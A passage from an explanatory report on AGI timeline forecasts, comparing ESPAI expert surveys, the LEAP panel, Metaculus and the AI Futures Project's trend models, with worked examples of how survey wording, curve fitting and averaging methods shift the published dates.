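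He also mentions a more radical reading, that expert opinion on the subject is "undefined or unstable" and respondents have no fixed view for a survey to uncover. Grace and colleagues come close to this view, writing that large effects from seemingly unimportant changes count against the accuracy of even the combined answers. The answers still have some use, because repeating the same wording allows a comparison between rounds. But the dates given for two descriptions of nearly the same machine differ by 69 years, far more than the sampling error on either date.

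### "Undisrupted" and "feasible"

The condition about disruption makes the 2047 date a conditional forecast. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of a disruption that would prevent HLMI by 2047, and who otherwise accepts the curve, should put the probability of HLMI by that year at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Their 50% date would be later than 2047. The published results don't show how much later the respondents' own dates would have been, because that depends on how likely they thought a disruption was.

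The phrase is also vague. An international agreement to slow AI research might disrupt it as much as a war would, but supporters of the agreement would hardly call it negative. Two respondents with the same expectations about such an agreement could therefore give different dates, depending on whether they thought they should leave it out of their estimates.

The word "feasible" separates what machines could do from what people use them for. The surveyors defined it precisely in their questions about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. A task was feasible if one of the laboratories with the most resources could build a system to do it within a year, and respondents were to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. For HLMI and FAOL, they set no time limit and gave only a general instruction to think about feasibility.

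These questions are about cost as well as technical ability, because the machines have to work "more cheaply" than people. A robot that performed surgery better than any surgeon but at twice the cost would not count. If it became cheaper than a surgeon, it would count even if every hospital refused to buy it. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to drive trucks by 2027. It did not predict that truck drivers would be out of work by then, which would also depend on how quickly firms replaced their trucks and whether the law still required a driver.

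### Percentages or odds

The largest wording effect on record is in estimates of risk rather than timing. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Some of them first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X." Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of almost a million, enough to turn a 5% risk into roughly 1 in 20 million.

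As Grace describes the experiment in the AI Impacts FAQ, those respondents got both the examples and the new answer format, so the result doesn't show which mattered. Asking for odds makes it easy to write a tiny number, while asking for a percentage may encourage people to pick a whole number between 0 and 100. But the lightning example alone could have had much the same effect, by suggesting the sort of number that fits a rare disaster.

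Grace doubts that the finding undermines the risk estimates in her survey. She argues that someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many of her respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be surprising if they had all meant a tiny chance. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and nobody has shown that answers given as odds are more accurate. These are good reasons not to replace the AI researchers' figures with much smaller ones, but weaker reasons to be confident in the figures, since AI Impacts has not reported trying the odds format on its respondents.

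Grace and her colleagues don't mention a similar experiment on dates. The effect would probably be small in the middle of a timeline, where a 50% chance is "1 in 2" and respondents don't have to express a very small probability. It could matter more at the early end. In the 2023 survey, the median probability of full automation of labor within ten years was 0%, and a respondent who typed 0 might have meant one in 300, one in a million or never.

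Experts asked for either odds or a percentage give their own estimate of the event. Forecasters sometimes ask experts to predict their colleagues' answers instead, as LEAP did in a question about scenarios for 2030. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its report after readers objected that it presented the answer to that question as an ordinary probability.

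## Turning many answers into one date

Grace and colleagues got the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and then averaging the curves. The respondents entered numbers and never saw the curves. AI Impacts didn't ask any of them whether HLMI would arrive in 2047, and perhaps none of them named that year.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

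Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, which are three points on a cumulative probability curve. Half the sample was given fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. Their median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. The other half gave probabilities for set years. The surveyors needed whole curves to combine the two sets of answers, because a year can't be averaged directly with a probability.

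The surveyors first removed answers that could not form a curve. In 2023 these made up about 1,350 of the 17,793 answers across all the milestones, or nearly 8%, and most were incomplete or gave lower probabilities for later years. If someone typed "2033" instead of a number of years, the surveyors changed it to 10.

To each remaining set of three points they fitted a gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. It puts no probability on the past and can have a long tail. Its density is

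*f*(*t*) = *t*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*),

where *t* is the number of years from now, *k* sets the shape, *θ* stretches the curve along the time axis and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. According to Adamczewski, the surveyors chose the *k* and *θ* that made the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))².

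Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the respondent's probabilities and *F* is the fitted cumulative curve. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 fits the answers of 5, 20 and 50 years well, giving cumulative probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88%.

Other answers fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every possible set of three points. Adamczewski found that when the gamma curve fit poorly, it tended to match two points and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor.

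He blames the squared-error rule, which counts a miss of five percentage points equally whether it falls at 50% or at 94%. He prefers log loss,

−Σ [*pᵢ* log *F*(*tᵢ*) + (1 − *pᵢ*) log(1 − *F*(*tᵢ*))],

which becomes very large when the curve is nearly certain of something the respondent doubted.

For HLMI, a straight line gives nearly the same date as the surveyors' fitted curves. In the fixed-years half of the sample, the average probability was 34.7% for 20 years ahead and 54.6% for 40. A line between those two points crosses 50% at about 35 years, and the curves gave 34. The same check isn't possible for full automation of labor (FAOL), because the average probability was only 25% at 50 years, the furthest date in the question. For these respondents, the date at which the average reaches 50% has to be extrapolated.

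### Averaging the curves

The second step takes each year in turn and averages everyone's probability that the machines will exist by then:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *Fᵢ*(*t*).

The result is the curve you'd get by picking one of the *n* respondents at random and adopting that person's beliefs.

A small example shows how this differs from averaging dates. Suppose that each respondent's curve has the form

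*F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*),

where *m* is the number of years to a 50% chance. (This is a gamma curve with *k* = 1.) Three respondents have *m* = 5, 40 and 40. The median respondent says 40 years, and the mean of the three dates is about 28. The averaged curve reaches 50% when

[(1 − 2^(−*t*/5)) + 2(1 − 2^(−*t*/40))] / 3 = 0.5,

which happens at about 19 years, a date that none of the three gave.

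After 19 years, the first respondent is 93% sure that the machines exist and the other two are each 28% sure, which averages to 50%. The first respondent contributes almost as much to the average as one person can, so the others don't need to add much to bring it to 50%. They add something because people who give 40 years as their 50% date still see some chance of earlier arrival, which their dates alone don't show.

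The next table keeps two respondents at 40 years and changes the third.

| Third respondent's 50% date | Median of the dates | Mean of the dates | 50% date of the averaged curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already here | 40 | 27 | 17 |
| 5 years | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| 40 years | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 400 years | 40 | 160 | 68 |
| Never | 40 | none | 80 |

Outliers in either direction can shift the averaged curve, but only by a limited amount, because each person's probability must lie between 0% and 100%. A late enough date can shift the mean of the dates by any amount. The third respondent's answer does not affect the median.

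No single person in a sample of 1,714 can have this much influence, but a minority can. If a tenth of respondents had *m* = 5 and the rest had *m* = 40, the averaged curve would reach 50% at 34 years.

The ESPAI answers show a similar pattern. In both halves of the sample, the averaged curve reached 50% earlier than the median answer, at 17 years instead of 20 in one half and 34 instead of 40 in the other. Combining the halves gives 24 years, slightly less than the midpoint of 17 and 34. Two of the simple curves above, with *m* = 17 and *m* = 34, also average to 50% at about 24 years, so this gap below the midpoint also seems to come from averaging probabilities instead of dates.

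### Which summary to use

The averaged curve suits a planner who doesn't know which respondents are right. If a third of the experts are nearly sure that something will happen within 20 years, the planner should take that possibility seriously even if the typical expert disagrees. Averaging can also cancel individual errors, but not an error that most respondents share.

The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks. People tend to read the 2047 date that way, and the terminology adds to the confusion. Grace and colleagues call 2047 the "median year," meaning the midpoint of the averaged curve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls it a "median estimate" of a 50% probability, which sounds like the answer of the middle respondent. Portfolio says respondents had to estimate the year in which the probability would reach 50%, but half of them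 estimated probabilities for years that AI Impacts had chosen.

The mean of the dates seems to have little use. In the fixed-probability half of the 2023 sample, the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, although 85% of respondents said 50 years or less. A single answer of a million years would account for most of that mean.

### Very late answers and "never"

Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" where the question asked for a number of years. In 2022 the surveyors replaced such answers with the latest year that anyone else had given, and in 2023 with 100,000,000 years. The effect on the mean is absurd. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 457,000 years, and 875 people were in that half of the sample. Since

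4 × 100,000,000 / 875 ≈ 457,000,

four people who wrote "never" appear to be responsible for practically the whole figure. For FAOL the mean was 784,000 years even for a 50% chance, which would take only about three such people.

Grace and colleagues say that the number they substituted hardly affected their results, which makes sense for the averaged curve. Whether someone's curve begins to rise in a million years or a hundred million, it is at zero throughout the next few centuries, the most that anyone would plot.

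The choice of curve is a bigger problem, because every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%. It can't represent a person who thinks there is, say, a 20% chance that the machines will never exist, whose curve should level off at 80%. That person might answer 10 years for a 10% chance, 50 years for a 50% chance and "never" for a 90% chance. No gamma curve passes near all three points. The squared-error rule would almost certainly match the first two and leave out the "never," so the fitted curve would wrongly show the person as sure that the machines will eventually exist.

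About 0.5% of people (four out of 875) seem to have answered "never" about HLMI, whereas 16.5% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said "never" when asked when a less demanding kind of machine would have a 90% chance of existing. Having to type the word into a box meant for a number may have put some ESPAI respondents off.

A respondent who answers the fixed-years questions with 0% for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead may expect the milestone in the 22nd century or never, and the answers don't show which. At least 15% of those who got this version of the FAOL question gave 0% for 50 years ahead, and presumably for the earlier dates as well. Any curve that stays near 0% until after 2073 fits such answers almost perfectly, whether it rises in 2100 or in 3000. The date when the curve rises therefore comes from the fitting software rather than from the respondent. This is a reason to trust the FAOL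 date less than the HLMI date, apart from any doubts about how people understood the two questions.

### Reanalysing the 2023 answers

AI Impacts hosts Adamczewski's report on its website and announced it on 16 December 2024 in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The announcement recommends his work and contains no separate calculations, so his figures are also the group's reanalysis. Adamczewski, who was not an author of the 2023 survey paper, wrote new code for the analysis because the old system consisted of notebooks that someone had to run by hand in a particular, undocumented order.

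Adamczewski varied the family of curves, the fitting rule and the method of combining the curves. The families were the gamma distribution, the related Weibull and generalised gamma distributions, and "flexible" curves of his own design that pass exactly through all three points. He fitted the standard families by both squared error and log loss. Changing the family or the fitting rule didn't change the combined curve much. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why the bad gamma fits affect the result so little, though most of the fits were acceptable. The mathematics of his flexible curves is proprietary, which would be a drawback if the results depended on them.

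How the curves are combined matters more. Adamczewski replaced the mean probability in each year with the median. Taking the median year at each probability gives the same curve. He believes this is always true but has not proved it. It is true at least for an odd number of respondents whose curves rise continuously, because most of them are at or above 50% in a given year exactly when most of their 50% dates fall in or before that year. The same reasoning applies to any other probability.

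The median curve starts below the averaged one, overtakes it later and is steeper. With Adamczewski's preferred settings, the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL, taken separately, stay close to the published 2047 and 2116. The early and late parts of the curves move much more. His table gives these dates for a 20%, 50% and 80% chance:

| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
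| FAOL, averaged gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL date in the second row is six years earlier than the published 2116, although the method is nominally the same. The 50% dates for the separate questions hardly depend on the method, so the 2073 date in the last row must come mainly from merging the questions. The 80% date in that row is earlier than the 80% date for either question alone because of the median.

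A median curve can make a divided group look certain because it leaves out a large minority. For FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near one. Suppose that 51% of people say 5% and 49% say 95%. The median is 5% and the mean is 49%. If a few people switch from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95% while the mean barely moves. The steepness of the median curve is therefore a poor measure of how sure the group is. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and he calls the mean a reasonable option. For planning, the mean seems the better choice.

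He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which some forecasters recommend because it gives more weight to extreme answers. (A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*).) If two people say 1% and 10%, their ordinary average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability, is 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. The larger drop is desirable if that person had good grounds for such a low number, but not if they were overconfident.

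The method fails on the ESPAI data because in nearly every year some curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single such curve pulls the result to the same extreme. Adamczewski could apply it only after replacing the most extreme probabilities with milder ones. When he limited the probabilities to between roughly 10% and 90%, he got about the same curve as the ordinary average. He thinks this discards a lot of information, since the survey specifically asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

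All these differences are much smaller than the disagreement among respondents. Of the people asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, the middle 70% gave answers from 7 to 50 years, or 2030 to 2073. Of those asked for the chance within 20 years, the middle 70% gave answers from 4% to 75%. Adamczewski first shaded the area that contained 95% of the individual curves, but it covered almost the entire graph, so he shaded the middle half instead. For his merged question, that half runs from 1% to 60% in 2048. Some of that spread comes from differences in wording, because he pooled people who had answered different questions, but each HLMI range comes from people who answered the same question.

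Researchers may not realise how much their estimates differ. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much."

Adamczewski recommends that anyone with room for only one sentence give two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates, rather than the 50% date alone. This is good advice for conveying uncertainty, but the outer dates also depend most on how analysts combine the answers. Averaging the curves puts the 80% date for FAOL at 2843, which reflects the use of gamma distributions more than the views of AI researchers. Anyone who quotes the outer dates should therefore say which method the analysts used.

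AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds. The 50% dates from the 2024 round should be comparable with the earlier ones whether AI Impacts averaged the curves or took their median. The 10% and 90% dates can be safely compared only if the method stayed the same.

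## Expert panels, forecasting platforms and models

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly, while ESPAI draws a new sample for each round. Forecasting platforms let participants revise their answers at any time. Model builders calculate a date from trends instead of using a questionnaire, though they still have to choose many of the numbers themselves.

### Who sits on LEAP

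The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it through 2028. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, say they looked for prominent experts whom policymakers would be inclined to consult. They recruited 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Because the institute chose them for their prominence, they don't represent a wider population as a random sample would. But the panel does include some of the people ESPAI tends to miss. Twenty of the experts, or only 6%, work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

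The institute puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest did well on a public forecasting site. The tournament and the site both dealt mainly with geopolitics over fairly short periods, so the superforecasters' records are little direct evidence of how well they can forecast AI decades ahead. A third group is made up of about 1,400 members of the public, largely people who were especially engaged in earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the US population.

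Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists answers to the second survey from 277 experts, or 82% of the panel. This response rate can't be compared with ESPAI's 15%, because everyone on the panel had already agreed to take part.

For many questions LEAP asks each person for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile instead of a single number. This makes it possible to separate individual uncertainty from disagreement, which an averaged curve runs together. If everyone's probability distributions are pooled into one, then

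total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to the first term and 51% to the second. So even if the experts all had the same central forecast, about half of the variation would remain.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey about how important AI will be by 2040. Participants answered on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Because the same people answered both times, these are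 changes of mind, but they concern AI's impact and not the date of AGI.

### Letting the panel decide

Some LEAP questions have answers that anyone can look up. In the spring 2026 survey, participants forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes this figure. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and each group's median forecast was between 3 and 4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

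AGI has no agreed test, so the institute asks respondents to forecast whether and when most of the panel will agree that it exists. Respondents first read a definition of AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. Respondents then give the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Finally, they estimate when this will happen, assuming that it does.

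The median expert gave an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but a slightly earlier date of 2047.

Someone who held the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so it would be wrong to report this as a 50% chance. Their estimate would reach 50% when the conditional curve reached 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures puts at about 2057. This conversion is rough because the median answers to the two questions may have come from different people.

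The definition is also easy to misquote. A footnote to the institute's own summary describes the milestone as exceeding "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

If the panel decides whether AGI exists, the question can be settled even if nobody devises a good test for it. But respondents have to forecast their colleagues' judgement as well as the technology, and a majority might agree only years after AGI arrived. LEAP is also due to end in 2028, so someone would have to reassemble a panel to settle a question about 2050. In an earlier tournament, in 2022, the institute instead asked whether one judge, Nick Bostrom, would affirm that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave that a 20.5% chance by 2050. The LEAP superforecasters' answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2047, but the change of judge may explain some of the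 increase.

A LEAP question about 2030 shows how confusing this kind of forecast can be. Panelists estimated what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been closest to a "slow," "moderate" or "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues at first described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, the wording the institute later corrected. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everybody will and a 77% chance that nobody will. If respondents reported the share they expected on average, the 23% is the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid," which is probably not how a newspaper reader would understand it.

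### Do economists and AI specialists disagree?

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between LEAP's groups of experts, such as economists and people at AI companies, and few of these differences were statistically significant. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, and the public expected less on most questions.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compared similar groups in more detail. They recruited economists who publish or speak on AI or teach in top-100 departments, employees of leading AI developers, policy researchers at US institutions, superforecasters and members of the public. Each respondent divided 100% among three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030:

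- In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are now. Respondents had to pick the closest scenario, so someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described would still have assigned their probability to it. On average, economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61.4%, which does not fit well with their image as sceptics about the technology.

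Economists were much more cautious about the consequences of the rapid scenario. If it comes true, they forecast annual growth of 3.5%. They also expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, two decades after machines have overtaken people at most tasks, compared with 62% now. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how soon it would arrive. This suggests that defining a timeline by economic effects adds another large source of disagreement to the existing one about the pace of technology. These results also make it more plausible that ESPAI's respondents were thinking about whether jobs would survive when they gave such late dates for full automation of labor.

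Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 ESPAI and Karger and colleagues' study, and helped to fund LEAP. The three projects use different methods, but sharing a funder makes them less independent of one another.

### Metaculus

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time. For a question about a date, each participant enters a probability distribution over years. Metaculus averages the participants' latest distributions, much as AI Impacts averages its curves, and gives more weight to those updated recently. The date people quote is the midpoint of the averaged distribution.

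Metaculus settles its questions by written conditions. Its question about "weakly general AI" requires one system to pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, solve puzzles about ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of a US college admissions test and learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question about the first "general AI" sets harder conditions, including a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine, and the assembly of a model car from instructions. These conditions are less open to dispute than the term "human-level", but a very capable system might not meet the first set for some time simply because nobody had tried it on the video game.

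The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, reproduces a graph that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, made in early 2025. It shows the average Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI falling from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The latest forecast would put AGI at about 2030.

The fall didn't continue. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, gives the early 2026 forecasts as February 2028 for weakly general AI and July 2033 for general AI. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed August 2028 and October 2032. Over roughly half a year, the forecast for the easier milestone moved six months later and the forecast for the harder one moved nine months earlier. It is hard to think of AI news that should have had both effects. Small movements like these may just reflect which participants happened to update their forecasts.

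Each question has between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, but they are volunteers, and people who expect AGI soon may be more inclined to forecast it. They can usually see the current combined forecast, so their answers aren't independent. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters, finds none of them especially reliable, and concludes that their forecasts neither rule in nor rule out AGI arriving soon.

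### Extrapolating from trends

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo and best known for a scenario called AI 2027, uses a model to work out when AI will reach a series of milestones. Three of them matter here:

- An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher can take over AI research as a whole.
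- A top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave dates for full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous models had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The model tracks the growth of "effective compute," computing power adjusted for improvements in software. To get a date, the forecasters must estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. At first they relied on METR's measurements of task length. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, added two other methods.

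**Task length.** In its simplest form, the calculation assumes that the length of task AI can complete doubles every *d* months. If it is now *H*₀ and an automated coder needs *H*, the wait is

*d* × log₂(*H* / *H*₀).

In May, METR measured a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that length doubled every four months, a rate assumed here for illustration, it would reach a month of a person's working time in 23 months and ten years' work in 51 months. The AI Futures Project admits that it doesn't know which length an automated coder must manage, or whether any finite length is enough. Its members also disagree with others about how far the doublings will speed up, which can greatly change the estimated date for an automated coder.

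**Coding speed-up.** This is the team's favourite method. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, then *u* − 1 is the gain, which would be zero if AI were no help. The simple version of the method assumes that the gain doubles at a steady rate:

wait = *d* × log₂((*u* needed − 1) / (*u* now − 1)).

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That is 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and gives a date of about May 2028. The table shows how the date changes if one of his estimates does.

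| Speed-up now | Doubling time of the gain | Speed-up needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months |

All the alternatives come from the same update. The 4 is the average from an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo treats the 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. METR thinks its study understated the effect because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Changing only the starting value moves the date by two and a half years. The needed speed-up matters much less, even though it sounds like the most speculative number, because raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling.

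**Revenue.** The third method relates the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. The team therefore assumed that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years.

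Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines the results. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him much the same date, but he chose the inputs for each one, which makes the agreement less reassuring. The team says it tried not to look at results while choosing inputs but may have been "subconsciously biased" towards its existing views.

The forecasters also adjust the model's output before publishing their dates. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. A third, Brendan Halstead, thought that the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%. These adjustments seem sensible, but they mean that the published dates still depend partly on expert judgement.

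In August the team also clarified the assumptions behind its dates. Some members had been allowing for government action to slow AI down and others had not. All of them now forecast what would happen if progress went as fast as is technically feasible.

### The forecast of November 2026

After changing its dates only slightly in August, the team changed them a great deal in its next update, mostly because of a report that METR published on 5 November after 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research.

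The AI Futures forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Lifland saying his median for the superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The forecast from a model with so many uncertain inputs can shift by years when one of them changes.

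Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report as proprietary. Zvi thinks the new dates are a move in the right direction but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind. He argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive, so AI assistance may explain less of the acceleration than METR thinks. He calculates that doubling the growth of that computing power would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even with no extra help from AI.

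Tadepalli also doubts what staff report about their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. He calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to have the latest AI instead of an older model, the median answer was 40%. He takes that to imply that the latest AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast.

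Neither figure measures quite the same thing as Kokotajlo's coding speed-up, but putting them into the simple formula with his other numbers shows how much the forecast depends on which one is used. A speed-up of 12 leaves about four months until an automated coder, while 1.3 leaves 30. Tadepalli's point that people exaggerate when asked for multiples is persuasive, though the OpenAI answers are also guesses, since they concern a choice that nobody has had to make.

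Another objection, made by Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that METR's task-length tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He cites internal OpenAI data from June to October 2026, when the length of real research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, the doubling time for real work is longer than the one forecasters have been using.

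### Comparing the dates

The table gives the most recent date from each source. The LEAP and ESPAI dates are those by which the estimated probability reaches 50% under the stated condition, and the Metaculus dates are the midpoints of the combined forecasts.

| Source and time of forecast | Date | What arrives | Who answered | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | The project's own forecasters | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
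| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | "Weakly general AI," by a set of tests | About 1,800 volunteers | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | "General AI," by harder tests | About 1,900 volunteers | None |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | 2042 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | Published AI researchers | No major disruption to science |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | 2047 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists (non-physical work) | Superforecasters | It happens before 2100 |
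| LEAP, April–May 2026 | 2050 | The same | Experts | It happens before 2100 |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | 2098 | FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply | Published AI researchers | None stated |

The two ESPAI dates are 56 years apart because of the questions asked, not because respondents disagree about AI. On Metaculus, where many of the same people probably answer both questions, the harder definition makes the forecast date about four years later.

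The AI Futures Project and LEAP disagree by more than their definitions can explain. A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower achievement than AGI, so the 2027 date exaggerates the gap somewhat. TED-AI is a fairer comparison. It has to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, whereas LEAP's AGI has to beat only the 90th percentile at 90% of the tasks in each job. TED-AI should therefore come later, if anything. Yet the AI Futures forecasters give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. LEAP's requirements about cost, commercial release and a majority vote might add a few years, and the AI Futures Project assumes there will be no slowdown of the kind LEAP's experts had to consider. The LEAP experts also answered six months before METR's report. After allowing for these differences, the two groups still disagree,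 probably by more than a decade.

The definitions would also suggest a later date for ESPAI than for LEAP, because HLMI covers physical tasks and has to be cheaper than human workers, which makes it the harder milestone. Yet ESPAI's date is eight years earlier than that of LEAP's experts. The samples, the question formats and the extra step of predicting a vote could all contribute to this difference.

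Ord thinks some of the apparent disagreement comes from reducing wide distributions to single years. Before the November update, Kokotajlo's most likely year for TED-AI was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050. Ord's own median, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. Two people with distributions like these can appear in the press as opponents even if they agree that AGI might well come within five years and might well take twenty.

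The remaining disagreement is largely about what happens after AI can do AI research. In the AI Futures model, TED-AI is a later research milestone. People who expect a longer wait usually reply, as Tadepalli notes, that progress in other fields also depends on things that faster AI research may not provide, like data collection. METR's report can't settle this because it covers only AI research at one company.

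## How accurate past estimates have been

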